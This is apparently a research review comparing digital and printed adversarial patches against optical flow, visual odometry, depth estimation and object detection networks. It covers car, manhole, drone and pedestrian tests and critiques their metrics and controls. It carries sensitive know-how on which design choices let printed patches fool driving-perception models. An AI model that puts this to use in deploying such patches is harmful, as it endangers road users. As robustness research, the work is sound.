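The researchers tested RAFT and PWC-Net on the moving plate and scored the output with an "invisibility" measure from 0 to 1, where 1 means the network outputs zero motion. Against RAFT, the score fell from 0.929 when the plate moved at 6 cm per second to 0.838 at 33 cm per second, and from 0.896 with the camera 30 cm away to 0.853 at 120 cm. PWC-Net's scores were similar. The attack worked best in moderate room light and less well in stronger light.

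These scores look high partly because much of the scene is still. The researchers report scores without an attack for only one experiment, which varied how many times RAFT refines its estimate. With 15 refinements, the score was 0.814 without the attack and 0.912 with it. With five, it was 0.900 without the attack and 0.935 with it. The lights therefore had a much smaller effect than a score of 0.9 suggests. The decline with speed is hard to interpret, because a slow plate produces little motion to detect even when the lights are off.

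Schrodi and colleagues concluded that well-designed flow networks are robust as long as the attacker has no access to the image stream. The infrared attack needs no such access and still affected RAFT, so that conclusion may be too broad. But You and colleagues report no end-point errors and did not test the attack digitally, so there is no synthetic result to compare with the physical one.

### Drones, simulated objects and the missing comparison

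The closest approach to a paired test comes from visual odometry, in which software estimates a camera's movement from its video. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (2022), Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues attacked TartanVO, which computes optical flow with PWC-Net and then infers the camera's movement from it (*TartanVO*, 2020).

Nemcovsky and colleagues made the patch follow its surface correctly from frame to frame. They also imitated the light on that surface, pixel by pixel:

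$$x' = H(p) \odot (x_{\text{white}} - x_{\text{black}}) + x_{\text{black}}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the patch warped to the camera's viewpoint, and $x_{\text{black}}$ and $x_{\text{white}}$ are images of the scene with the surface entirely black or white. If a pixel's value is 0.05 when the surface is black and 0.65 when it is white, a mid-grey patch value of 0.5 gives that pixel a value of 0.35.

The researchers tested patches on flights they had not used for the optimisation. In a rendered city, the best patch covered 22.2% of the image on average and raised the error in the estimated position to 61% of the distance flown, or 237% of the error with a black surface. In footage from a real drone in an indoor arena, a patch covering 8.8% of the image raised the error to 19% of the distance, or 128% of the error with a black surface.

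Most of that difference may be due to patch size. In the rendered city, smaller patches covering 10.2% and 7.5% of the image gave 184% and 120%, and the result from the real footage lies between them. The flights also differed in length, at 10 m in the city and about 1.6 m in the arena. The second experiment was also an overlay test, despite the word "Physical" in the title. The drone, room and camera were real, but software inserted the patch into the recorded frames, using markers around a screen to position it.

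The patch had less effect when the simulated drone steered by its own estimates. After 45 m, the error was 71% of that distance, only 1.12 times the error with a black surface, because the error was already large without the attack.

More recent work has mostly been done in software. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori attack another kind of visual odometry with a patch whose content moves in a fixed direction, and test it in simulated environments. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) measures end-point errors after adding faint noise to the first frame, noise that no printed object could imitate.

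In November 2026, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues still described adversarial textures on moving objects as unexplored in optical flow (*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, 2026). They optimised textures for rendered spheres and cubes flying towards a camera. A small additional network judged whether the object would hit the camera, using the internal signals of either RAFT or a model of a fly's visual system. For the fly model, they could disrupt this judgement with a texture made without access to the network, by reversing a simple correlation between neighbouring points over time. As with the stripes, the weakness lay in how the model matches patterns over time. The textures kept a consistent shape and motion as the objects approached, but the researchers scored only the accuracy of the hit-or-miss judgement and reported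 no flow error.

None of these studies tested the same patch both as an overlay and as a print, with the same flow network and the same score. It is therefore unknown whether printing makes a patch less effective against optical flow networks, or by how much.

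## Depth estimation from a single camera

For depth estimation, unlike optical flow, one team has measured the error its patch causes both in edited images and on a real car. The error on the road was less than half the best-known figure for patches overlaid on images, but much of that difference may have causes other than printing.

### Why a flat pattern can change a distance

A photograph contains no direct measurement of distance, but streets are regular enough for a network to learn substitutes. Suppose a level camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels sits $h$ metres above a flat road. A car $H$ metres tall appears $s$ pixels tall, and its wheels touch the road $v$ pixels below the horizon. Its distance is then

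$$z = \frac{fh}{v} = \frac{fH}{s}$$

If a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and sits 1.5 m above the road, a 1.6 m tall car 7 m away appears 160 pixels tall, with its wheels 150 pixels below the horizon. At 14 m, both numbers halve. The photographs that networks learn from follow these formulas, though the networks don't apply them explicitly. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka and colleagues cite an analysis by van Dijk and de Croon, who argued that depth networks rely on features such as vertical position and texture.

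A sticker on the back of a car changes the car's texture but not its height or the position of its wheels. Those two cues still indicate 7 m, but the network's estimate doesn't have to agree with them. Yamanaka and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced one network's estimate for a given area. The influence came from a wide region around the area until they pasted a patch there, after which it came mostly from the patch. They show this for only one scene, but it fits the idea that a strong pattern can make a network disregard the cues around it.

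### Depth error and affected area

In 2022, Cheng, Liang and colleagues, in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, scored their patches with two measures that several later studies adapted. If $D$ is the predicted depth map without the patch, $D'$ the map with it, and $M$ a mask that equals 1 in the region of interest, the mean depth error and the share of affected pixels are

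$$E_d = \frac{\sum |D - D'| \odot M}{\sum M}, \qquad R_a = \frac{\sum \mathbb{1}\big[\,|D - D'| \ge \tau\,\big] \odot M}{\sum M}$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest change that counts. Both the region and the threshold vary between papers.

| Study | Region | A pixel counts as affected if |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The whole object | Its depth changes by at least 10 m |
| *APARATE* | A box around the object | Its normalised value changes by more than 0.1 (close objects) or 0.01 (far objects) |
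| *SAAM* | The patch only | Its value changes by more than 0.1 |
| *Adversarial Manhole* | The road, relative to the patch's area | Its depth changes by more than 25% |

A 99% affected area in *SAAM* means that the estimated depth changed for almost all of the patch's own pixels, while 65% in Cheng and colleagues' results means that it changed by at least 10 m for most of a car.

An average error in metres can also mislead. If a tenth of the pixels on a car 7 m away jump to 80 m and the rest stay correct, the mean error is 7.3 m. Many networks predict disparity, which is inversely proportional to depth, so a drop in disparity can easily produce a large error in metres. Halving the disparity adds 7 m to the predicted distance of a car 7 m away, but 35 m to that of a car 35 m away. When a patch makes an object look nearer, the error can't exceed the object's true distance, so these patches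 tend to score lower than ones that make objects look farther away.

### The first printed patches

*Monocular Depth Estimators* (2020) describes a patch attack that came a few months before Yamanaka and colleagues' attack. Its patches covered about 0.5% to 2% of each KITTI street image. But Yamanaka and colleagues appear to have been the first to attack depth estimation with printed patches in real scenes.

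Yamanaka and colleagues optimised each patch to make the network estimate the patch area's depth as either 3 m or 150 m, wherever the patch was. To imitate perspective, their software moved each corner at random by up to a tenth of the patch's side length, horizontally and vertically. If all four corners move inwards by the maximum, the patch becomes 80% as wide, which corresponds to a view from about 37 degrees off-centre. Most random draws distort the patch much less. The software also rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise.

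The experiments covered two networks, one by Guo and colleagues and one by Lee and colleagues. When overlaid on images, the patches produced roughly the intended depth on Guo's network but had a limited effect on Lee's. Printed patches followed the same pattern. On Guo's network, a print worked upright and when turned 15 degrees either way. On Lee's, a print intended to look 150 m away had almost no effect near the bottom of the picture, where that network tends to predict short distances, but came closer to the intended result near the top. This would be expected if a patch's vertical position can counteract the effect of its texture.

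Yamanaka and colleagues report their results as depth maps, with no error figures for either the overlays or the prints. They also give no print size or distance from the camera. Their test shows that printed patches can change predicted depth, but not how much of the effect remained after printing.

### One patch method in software and on the road

Cheng and colleagues tried to increase the predicted distance of a whole object instead of only the area under the patch. With a patch in the middle of a car's rear, this change of objective raised the mean error over the car from 8.47 m to 14.95 m. The patch's position mattered as much. Patches covering a ninth of the car's rear caused errors of 3.23 m to 14.95 m at nine fixed positions, and 16.84 m when the software chose the position.

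In their overlay tests, Cheng and colleagues pasted a photograph of the car into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 m from the camera, and estimated depth with the Monodepth2 network. For the road test, described in their supplement, they printed a patch, stuck it on a BMW X1 and followed the car at 7 to 10 m while filming with a phone. They drove each of three routes once without the patch and once with it, and evaluated five frames per second.

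| Route | Error without patch | Error with patch | Car detected without patch | Car detected with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 m | 6.73 m | 98.32% | 9.62% |
| 2 | 0.77 m | 8.92 m | 85.92% | 2.70% |
| 3 | 0.62 m | 7.68 m | 86.57% | 2.49% |
| All | 0.64 m | 7.77 m | 90.70% | 5.16% |

Monodepth2's error was low without the patch, so it was not simply failing on unfamiliar streets. If each route counts as one case, the patch raised the error by about 7 m on average, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 10 m. But the test used one car, one phone and apparently one print, and included no drive with an ordinary sticker of the same size.

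The overlay results vary between tests, so the drop from 16.84 m in the overlay test to 7.77 m in print may not all be due to printing. In the supplement, a test of how well patches transfer between cars and networks gives 12.84 m for a black SUV with its own patch and the same network. Another overlay test, with what the researchers call their default settings, gives 7.69 m, almost the same as the printed result. The researchers don't explain these differences. Distance may also have contributed to the drop, because the road test included distances of up to 10 m, and in the overlays the error shrank as the car moved away.

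The detection rates suggest an even smaller gap. Software converted each depth map into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and a detector called PointPillars looked for cars in it. In the overlays, the patch made the detector miss the car in 95 of 100 scenes where it had found the car without the patch. On the road, detections fell from 90.70% to 5.16% of frames, a relative fall of about 94%. The depth error may have halved with the same practical effect because, once a car's point cloud is distorted enough for the detector to miss it, further distortion makes no difference.

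Zhao and colleagues also tested patches both as digital overlays and in print. They let the computer choose the patch's shape and position. Against Monodepth2, the overlays caused an error of about 19 m whether the patch was rectangular, four-sided or circular, so shape mattered little when the aim was to make the car look farther away. For the printed test, with the car 7 m from the camera, they report only that errors exceeded 7 m.

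| Study | Measure | Overlay | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamanaka and colleagues | Depth in the patch area | Depth maps only | Depth maps only |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mean error over the car | 7.69 to 16.84 m | 7.77 m |
| Cheng and colleagues | Detections lost | 95% | About 94% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mean error over the car | About 19 m | More than 7 m |

"More than 7 m" is a lower limit, so the size of Zhao and colleagues' gap is unknown. They write that intense light suppressed the printed pattern and that rain, snow and poor visibility also significantly reduced its effect, because the camera could not capture the details. They don't report the error under any of these conditions, so a tester can't predict from their account how much less effective a patch would be on a bright or rainy day.

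The claim that the patch affected over 98% of the car should also be read carefully. The published formula counts pixels that differ from the depth the attacker wanted, so a high share would indicate failure. The accompanying text refers instead to pixels whose depth the patch altered, and the 98% figure is presumably the share of those pixels.

### Manhole covers in a simulator

The manhole-cover patch in *Adversarial Manhole* is meant to make a car stop or swerve for an obstacle that isn't there. It should therefore reduce the predicted depth and keep the segmentation model from labeling the area as road. The researchers generated 2,656 images of towns in the CARLA simulator, with a camera 1 m above the road, and reserved a fifth of them for testing. They used each pixel's known depth to render the patch flat on the road.

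On the test images, the patch changed Monodepth2's predicted depth in the patch area by 43% on average. A plain cover, an artistic cover and a random pattern changed it by 3% to 4%, so nearly all of the effect came from the optimised pattern. The region with errors above 25% was more than twice the size of the patch. DDRNet, the segmentation model, stopped labelling 96% of the patch area as road, compared with 0% for the three controls. Unlike the score in Nesti and colleagues' poster tests, this score counts only labels on the patch.

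Laying the patch flat mattered because, from a camera 1 m high, a cover 2.2 m ahead is viewed at about 66 degrees from the vertical and appears roughly 41% of its true length. When the researchers replaced the depth-based method with ordinary random changes of position and perspective during optimisation, the depth error fell from 42% to 25% and success against segmentation fell from 97% to 1%.

The researchers then put the cover into the simulator and recorded a car approaching it. The depth error peaked at 45%, close to the test-image average, but segmentation success peaked at only 75%. The patch began to affect depth estimates when the car was 2.4 m away, and segmentation at 2.2 m. At 25 mph, the car would reach the cover about a fifth of a second after the depth error began. Cheng and colleagues use 7 m as the braking distance at that speed, so the car could not stop in front of the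 cover, though sudden braking could still be dangerous. The researchers did not print the cover, so the effects of ink, a worn road surface and a real lens remain untested.

### Overlays with uncertain distances

The scores of two depth attacks by overlapping teams, *APARATE* and *SAAM*, come from overlays.

*APARATE* calls its patch physical, but the researchers tested it by pasting it onto cars and people in 100 KITTI scenes. They rescaled each disparity map so that the nearest point was 1 and the farthest 0. On Monodepth2, the patch changed the rescaled disparity of close objects by 0.55. The researchers treated this change as a 55% increase in distance, which would make a car 20 m away appear to be 31 m away.

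The paper assumed a range of 100 m and assigned disparity values above 0.5 to the first 50 m, but disparity doesn't convert to distance in this way. If 0 stands for a very distant point, distance is inversely proportional to disparity, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.25 makes the predicted distance 3.2 times as large. A value of 0.5 corresponds to only twice the distance of the nearest point, or 20 m if that point is 10 m away. The paper's claim of an average error above 14 m is therefore weaker evidence than the normalised values, although the true error could well be higher.

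*SAAM* disguises its patch as a picture that could hang on a wall, and tests it in photographs of rooms. Its untargeted patches caused errors of 0.57 to 0.62 on the DiverseDepth network and 0.41 to 0.49 on two newer ones, MIMDepth and GLPDepth. Making the patch seven times larger barely changed these figures, probably because the measure covers only the patch area. The tables don't compare the patch with an ordinary picture of the same size. The strength of the disguised pattern is also unclear, because the text allows each pixel to differ from the original picture by up to 0.3, but the list of settings gives 0.03. A pattern as faint as 0.03 could easily be lost among a printer's colour errors.

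Comparisons between these attacks depend heavily on who runs them. In *APARATE*, Yamanaka and colleagues' method scores 0.13, against 0.55 for the new patch. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the same method causes an error of 1.45 m, against 19.18 m for their own, but they tested it on Monodepth2 with patches that Yamanaka and colleagues had made for two other networks. *Adversarial Manhole* ran the original code with its own settings, and the older method reached 35%, not far below the new patch's 43%.

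### Newer models and other kinds of pattern

Most of these results come from Monodepth2, which is the easiest target in several of the comparisons. In Cheng and colleagues' overlays, the error on a car was 16.84 m for Monodepth2 but 6.31 m for ManyDepth, which uses several frames. A patch made for Monodepth2 changed ManyDepth's estimate by only 0.30 m.

Jiang and colleagues tested their switchable patch, which coloured light activates, on Monodepth2, ManyDepth, MiDaS and Depth Anything, a set that includes larger pretrained models. When they optimised the patch for the model under attack, 56% to 85% of the attacks on edited images succeeded. MiDaS was the most robust overall. Patches transferred poorly between the convolutional models (Monodepth2 and ManyDepth) and the transformers (MiDaS and Depth Anything).

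An attack counted as successful if the depth error was at least 14% of the true distance, or 1 m for a car 7 m away, so the success rates don't imply errors as large as those Cheng and colleagues found. MiDaS and Depth Anything in their usual form also predict relative depth, so a tester has to set the scale before calculating a meaningful percentage error. In their printed depth test, Jiang and colleagues put the patch on the back of a car but used only Monodepth2. The overlay results are therefore evidence that large pretrained models are vulnerable to patches fitted to them, but not that printed patches would work against those models.

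Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* that flat patches affect only a small region and fail from many viewpoints, so they cover the object in a three-dimensional texture instead. Cheng and colleagues' road test is partial evidence against the first claim, because the printed patch made the detector miss the whole car. The test provides no evidence on the second claim, because the camera always followed the car from behind.

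A patch can lose detail even when it is projected rather than printed. *DepthCloak* (Wen, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that projecting a digital patch onto a vehicle can blur or remove parts of the patch in the camera's image, partly because the vehicle's surface isn't flat. Kusakabe and colleagues optimised their projections on the real object and made parts of their targets disappear from the depth map. Attacks on stereo systems, such as *DepthVanish* and *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, have to be judged separately.

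### Clean predictions and measured distances

$E_d$ uses the network's own prediction without the patch as its reference, so, like the optical flow measure of Scheurer and colleagues, it counts improvements as damage. Suppose a car is 7 m away, and the network predicts 8 m without the patch and 6.5 m with it. The measured change is 1.5 m, although the patch has made the prediction more accurate.

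The possible discrepancy has a limit. If $z$ is the true distance, then at every pixel

$$\Big|\,|D' - z| - |D' - D|\,\Big| \le |D - z|$$

so the true error and the measured change can differ by no more than the network's error on the clean image. Monodepth2's average error on the unpatched BMW was 0.64 m. If it was about as accurate in the overlays, a change of 16.84 m can't be an artefact of the reference. With a threshold of 1 m, an error of that size could decide whether an attack counts as a success. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by also requiring the prediction to be within 5% of the true distance when the light is off.

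The depth predicted for the clean image can also be the wrong reference for the patch's own pixels. *SAAM* pastes patches at random places in a room and compares the result with the depth of whatever was there before. This works for a print hung on a wall, which is at practically the same distance as the wall. But if the patch covers the gap between two chairs, a real print would need something to hold it up, and the correct depth would be that of the print, not the wall behind it.

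Cheng and colleagues had no clean version of each frame from their road test, so they calculated the reference distance as $z = fH/s$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length, $H$ is the car's known height and $s$ is its height in the picture. If the car is 300 pixels tall in the picture, a 3-pixel error in measuring its height makes the distance wrong by about 1%, or 8 cm at 8 m. The result for the printed patch is therefore an error relative to an independently calculated distance, while the result for the overlaid patch is a change from the network's own prediction on the clean image.

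## Object detection: the same patches measured in software and in print

Detection tests need little labelling, and several teams have used them to compare pasted patches with printed ones. Some printed patches lost nearly all their effect and others lost none. Printed patches failed most completely in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who filmed them from a drone in the Californian desert.

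Of the three scores in the table, confidence and objectness describe single objects, while mAP describes a whole set of images and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Study | Patch and detector | Synthetic result | Physical result | Captures in print | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biton and colleagues | Patches for five objects, YOLOv3 | Confidence 0.96 → 0.55 | 0.96 → 0.88 | One reported score per object | None |
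| Biton and colleagues | Patches for five objects, Faster R-CNN | Confidence 0.98 → 0.77 | 0.98 → 0.93 | One reported score per object | None |
| Du and colleagues | Car roof, street, YOLOv3 | Objectness down 71% | Down 66–80% | 4,699 frames for both street patches | Random pattern, software only |
| Du and colleagues | Strips around car, street, YOLOv3 | Objectness down 81% | Down 25–57% | Included in the row above | Random pattern, software only |
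| Du and colleagues | Car roof, car park, YOLOv3 | Objectness down 88% | Down 25–79% | 1,084 frames | Random pattern, software only |
| Woo and Lee | Car roof and strips around car, YOLOv3 | Objectness down 73% (roof) and 86% (strips) | No new test | – | Random pattern, software only |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Two patch sizes, Faster R-CNN trained on aerial photographs | mAP 0.45 → 0.19 (small) and 0.00 (large) | No visible effect | 22 videos | Random pattern, software only |
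| *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* | A4 sheet on a person's chest, YOLOv4-tiny | A person missed in 39–69% of images | Person missed for 69 frames in a row | One reported run per patch | Random pattern in software, blank paper in print |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* | Patches on vehicles and people, three detectors | mAP 0.28, against 0.50 with a white patch | Example pictures only | Not reported | Grey, white and noise patches, software only |

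### Ten printed patches at half a metre

Biton and colleagues optimised patches for a small model car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, with separate patches for each of two detectors. They photographed the objects from 0.5 m. Mean confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patches and 0.90 with the printed ones. The printed patches therefore lowered confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital ones.

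The cup accounts for about nine tenths of the drop in confidence that remained in print. With the printed patch, YOLOv3's confidence in the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.58, and Faster R-CNN's fell from 1.00 to 0.85. On the other four objects, the digital patches lowered average confidence from 0.96 to 0.71, while the printed ones lowered it only to 0.95. In a later experiment with the same kinds of object, the patch covered about 15% of the cup's area but only 6% of the car's, so confidence in the cup may have fallen more because the sticker hid more of it. The researchers report no test with a blank sticker, which would have settled this.

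Confidence scores also make the digital patches look more successful than a pass-or-fail count would. At a threshold of 0.5, only two of the ten digital patches would have hidden their object, and none of the printed ones would have. The success rate would fall from 20% to zero, which is a complete loss of effect but a smaller drop in percentage points than the fall in confidence might suggest.

The researchers also tried the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch (NAP), an existing design that resembles an ordinary picture, on the potted plant. In software, it lowered the confidence of three detectors by 0.12 to 0.18. With the printed version, Faster R-CNN's confidence was the same as without a patch, RetinaNet's was 0.03 higher and SSD's was 0.01 lower.

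### Learning the patch through the camera

Biton and colleagues avoided the step from file to print by optimising patches in the physical scene. A projector cast the current pattern onto the object, a camera photographed it, and software used the photograph to update the pattern for the next projection. Across four objects, YOLOv3's confidence averaged 0.14 with these projected patches and 0.87 with printed patches optimised in software.

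The researchers conclude that learning in the physical world removes the transfer problem under suitable conditions. However, the projected patches differed from the printed ones both in how the software had optimised them and in using light instead of ink. The projected patches also altered the image about four times as much as the printed ones did, measured against photographs of the clean objects. The researchers suggest that light spilling onto the surroundings may be one reason.

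In a further set of runs on the four objects, YOLOv3's confidence fell by an average of 85% with the projected patches and only 27% with the digital ones. This is another sign that the projector did more than make up for the errors of printing and photography. If learning through the camera had only removed those errors, the projected patches should have worked about as well as the digital ones. Printing a pattern learned through the camera, or projecting one optimised in software, would help to separate the effect of the learning from the effect of the projected light.

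The projected patches also seem to have worked best from a narrow range of views. When the researchers used both lenses of a stereo camera and kept the higher of the two scores, average confidence rose from 0.14 to 0.44. Keeping the higher score can only raise the result, but the car's increase from 0.16 to 0.59 is large for two lenses in the same camera.

The attack also grew stronger with distance. The median reduction in the model car's confidence was under 1% at 0.5 m, 16% at 1 m and 77% at 1.5 m. Beyond 1.5 m, the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the attack worked best where the detector was already close to failing. A printed patch photographed from 1.5 m still left the car's confidence at 0.96, so the prints did not fail only because the camera was too close.

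Outdoors, the method lowered the detector's confidence from 0.95 to zero for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. That test did not include a printed patch for comparison. The method also requires a stationary object with a surface to project onto, so a printed patch remains more practical for anything that moves.

### Roof patches on a street and in a car park

Du and colleagues provide the clearest case of a patch that lost no effectiveness when printed. They photographed a street from a tenth floor, about 40 m up, and used 780 of the photos to optimise a patch for car roofs. In each photo, they scaled the patch to roughly its real size and varied its rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. They then printed it at 1.19 m by 0.84 m and filmed it on a grey car and a white one.

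The roof patch reduced objectness by 71% when overlaid digitally on street images, and by an average of 73% when printed and tested in six combinations of car, light and motion. The printed patch's reductions ranged from 66% on the moving grey car to 80% on the white car parked in the shade, so neither sunlight nor motion made much difference.

The same method did much worse in the car park test described earlier, which the researchers filmed from a drone at 60 m. The reduction averaged 88% in overlays and 51% in print. Both tests included the grey and white cars, which helps narrow down the reasons. When the cars were parked in the sun with a roof patch, the white car's objectness fell by 72% on the street and 25% in the car park, and the grey car's fell by 75% and 49%. The cars and the presence of sunlight therefore can't explain the difference, but the height, the camera and the patch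 itself also changed.

A random roof pattern, pasted into the pictures as a control, reduced objectness by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. If printed random patterns had the same effect as pasted ones, the optimised pattern would have added 44 percentage points to the reduction on the street and nothing in the car park.

### A change of order that depends on the score

Du and colleagues also tested three strips laid on the ground around a car. In overlays on the street, the strips reduced objectness by 81%, more than the roof patch did. In print, the roof patch did better. With the cars parked in the sun, it reduced objectness by 75% for the grey car and 72% for the white one, while the strips reduced it by 57% and 25%.

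Woo and Lee optimised new patches and tested them in software. The strips around the car produced the largest reduction, 85.51%, followed by the roof patch at 72.59% and a pair of strips along the car's sides at 67.43%. Their printed results come from Du and colleagues. The table's caption credits the earlier paper, and all eleven values and both totals of video frames match. The reversal that Woo and Lee report, mentioned earlier, is therefore not a second physical result.

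Their new software results are useful because they include mAP as well as objectness. mAP was 0.562 without a patch, 0.060 with the roof patch and 0.075 with the strips around the car, so by this measure the roof patch was already slightly more effective in software. It was also more effective in the other five comparisons, which used weather effects or random patterns. A tester who ranked the overlays by mAP would have chosen the roof patch before printing anything, and the printed test would not have changed that choice.

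The two scores can disagree because a patch may greatly reduce the average objectness of cars and still leave some cars above the detector's reporting threshold. Woo and Lee's explanation for the reversal, that a roof patch is more consistently visible, is plausible, but the evidence for the reversal comes from two recordings of strips. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) also left the targets uncovered and put patterns around them, and they report strong results in real scenes.

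### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone followed the Jeep, mostly at 400 feet (122 m), and recorded 22 videos. The researchers ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on the footage and checked whether they drew false boxes inside the patches or missed objects nearby. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

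They then checked several possible reasons for the failure. Digital patches pasted into the desert footage worked, so the scenery was not the problem. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced many false boxes, while photographs of a white wall produced none, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. But in a phone photograph of the whole Jeep with several prints attached, there were no false boxes on the patches.

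The prints most likely failed because they appeared too small in the video. The pasted patches were 160 or 320 pixels wide, whereas the largest prints were 1.22 m wide. If the drone's camera had a focal length of about 1,400 pixels, which is plausible for video of this resolution, such a print would have been only 14 pixels wide from 122 m. In a software test, reducing either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size was enough to remove the effect completely. A patch pasted in at the print's apparent size would therefore probably have failed too.

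Only one of the eight patches was randomly resized during optimisation, to between half and twice its original size. It did no better than the others in the desert, but a reduction from 160 pixels to 14 is far outside that range.

The patches were also less effective digitally than the fall in mAP suggests. On one version of the detector, trained on drone pictures of a military vehicle, the larger patch reduced mAP from 0.71 to 0.02. But average recall, which measures how many of the objects present the detector finds, only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the vehicle, and the patch mainly added false boxes around it, so a print that worked equally well would not have hidden the Jeep.

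Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial patches are not a serious threat to current overhead detectors, though they stress that they tested one kind of attack with limited resources. Du and colleagues' results with roof patches are evidence against such a broad conclusion. Their patches were of similar size, but they optimised them at the right scale for the site and filmed them from a half or a third of the height. They also attacked a detector that recognised the unpatched cars with high confidence, whereas Hartnett and colleagues' example frames show the Jeep labelled as a haul truck or a building. The right scale does not guarantee success, since Shrestha and colleagues' printed decal was also the right scale for its height and never succeeded, although that test was too small to establish a gap between software and print.

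### A person filmed from a moving car

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* provides the strongest evidence that a printed patch can hide a person. The researchers filmed from a car approaching a standing person at about 7 km/h from 20 m away. When the person held blank paper, YOLOv4-tiny's detection confidence stayed above 0.9. With the optimised patch, the detector missed the person for 69 consecutive frames (2.3 seconds), from when the car was less than about 4 m away until it reached the person.

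The blank sheet makes it unlikely that the paper alone hid the person, but the result covers only the end of the approach. At 7 km/h, the car would need about ten seconds to cover 20 m, so the 69 frames are a little over a fifth of the recording. The researchers don't report the share of frames with a missed detection over the whole drive, and they argue that failures farther away matter less for safety.

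They also printed three earlier patches. The table compares the longest undetected run for each with its success rate in software against the same detector. In software, an image counts as a success if at least one person in it has no overlapping box. The patches tested in software were optimised on a different detector, YOLOv2, and the paper does not state whether the printed patches were the same files.

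| Patch | Success in software | Longest undetected run in print |
|---|---|---|
| New patch | 51% | 69 frames |
| T-SEA | 44% | 9 frames |
| NAP | 31% | 5 frames |
| AdvPatch, by Thys and colleagues | 26% | 12 frames |
| Random pattern | 23% | Not tested |

The new patch led in both tests. It beat T-SEA by six percentage points in software, and in print its longest run of frames without a detection was more than seven times as long as T-SEA's. Part of the larger gap in print may come from the measure, because a single detection ends a run. A patch that repeatedly hid the person for nine frames and then failed for one would have a longest run of only nine frames. The short runs therefore don't prove that the earlier patches rarely worked, and one detection could also have cut the new patch's 69-frame run in half.

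*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) confirms the effect of distance with a larger set of photographs, 540 frames of a printed patch taken with a phone. The patch became less effective as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m, with the detector's average precision rising from 60% to 85%. It also became less effective as the light increased, as did one of Schack and colleagues' printed patches.

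The same experiment tested defences. Local Gradient Smoothing, which was also tested on optical flow, and NAPGuard, which locates patches, both worked against the print. PAD, which finds and removes patches, did well in software but did worse than many of the others in the photographs because it often mistook people for patches. Moving from overlays to photographs can therefore change the ranking of defences as well as of attacks.

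### Success without a measured comparison

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (April 2026) reports good software controls for its attack. Averaged over three detectors on a standard set of photographs, mAP was 0.54 with a grey patch, 0.56 with random noise, 0.50 with a white patch and 0.28 with the optimised patch. Covering part of an object therefore explains only some of the drop in mAP.

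The evidence from print is much weaker. In one test, the researchers printed whole pictures that already contained the patch and photographed the printouts. This includes the effects of printing and photography, but the object is printed too, and its size and position relative to the patch are the same as in the file. In the other test, they put printed patches on vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors. The paper describes the success rates as consistently high, but it shows only examples and gives neither the rates nor the number of photographs. The examples establish that the patches can work in print, but don't establish that they work as often as they do in software.

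*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a more systematic test of a patch worn by volunteers. The researchers printed the patch at 24 cm by 24 cm and ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They report that success stayed high across the conditions. Twenty trials can distinguish a patch that usually works from one that seldom does, but they are too few to detect a modest loss, because even 20 successes in 20 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of 86%. The researchers compared the results with those for volunteers who wore no patch, so the effect of covering part of the body remains unknown.

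### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Distance explains only part of the disagreement between these results. It probably accounts for the failure in the desert, and it limited the pedestrian patch to the last few metres. But Biton and colleagues' prints failed at half a metre, while Du and colleagues' roof patches worked from 40 m. The number of pixels a print fills, compared with the number it filled during optimisation, is a better guide to whether it will work than distance is.

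How the patches were prepared may matter more. Biton and colleagues and Hartnett and colleagues saw the largest losses, and both used attacks from a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Hartnett and colleagues left out random transformations for all but one patch, and Biton and colleagues used the library's default settings. The three attacks with better printed results (on car roofs, on the pedestrian and in the April 2026 study of driving) all included random variations and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. However, NAP was also designed for physical use, and it failed in Biton and colleagues' test and had the shortest run in the moving-car test. With so few studies, the pattern could be a coincidence.

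The small number of views is a less convincing explanation for the extreme results. Biton and colleagues report only ten scores for printed patches in their main comparison, but all ten stayed above 0.5, and Hartnett and colleagues found no successful attacks in 22 videos. Chance could more easily explain the differences between Du and colleagues' cars, because they tested only three.

Missing controls can't explain the failures either, since subtracting the effect of a blank patch would only make a weak printed patch look weaker. Missing controls can make successes look larger than they are, as the car park results suggest. The moving-car test is the only one in the first table with a printed control, and its patch still had an effect when compared with that control.

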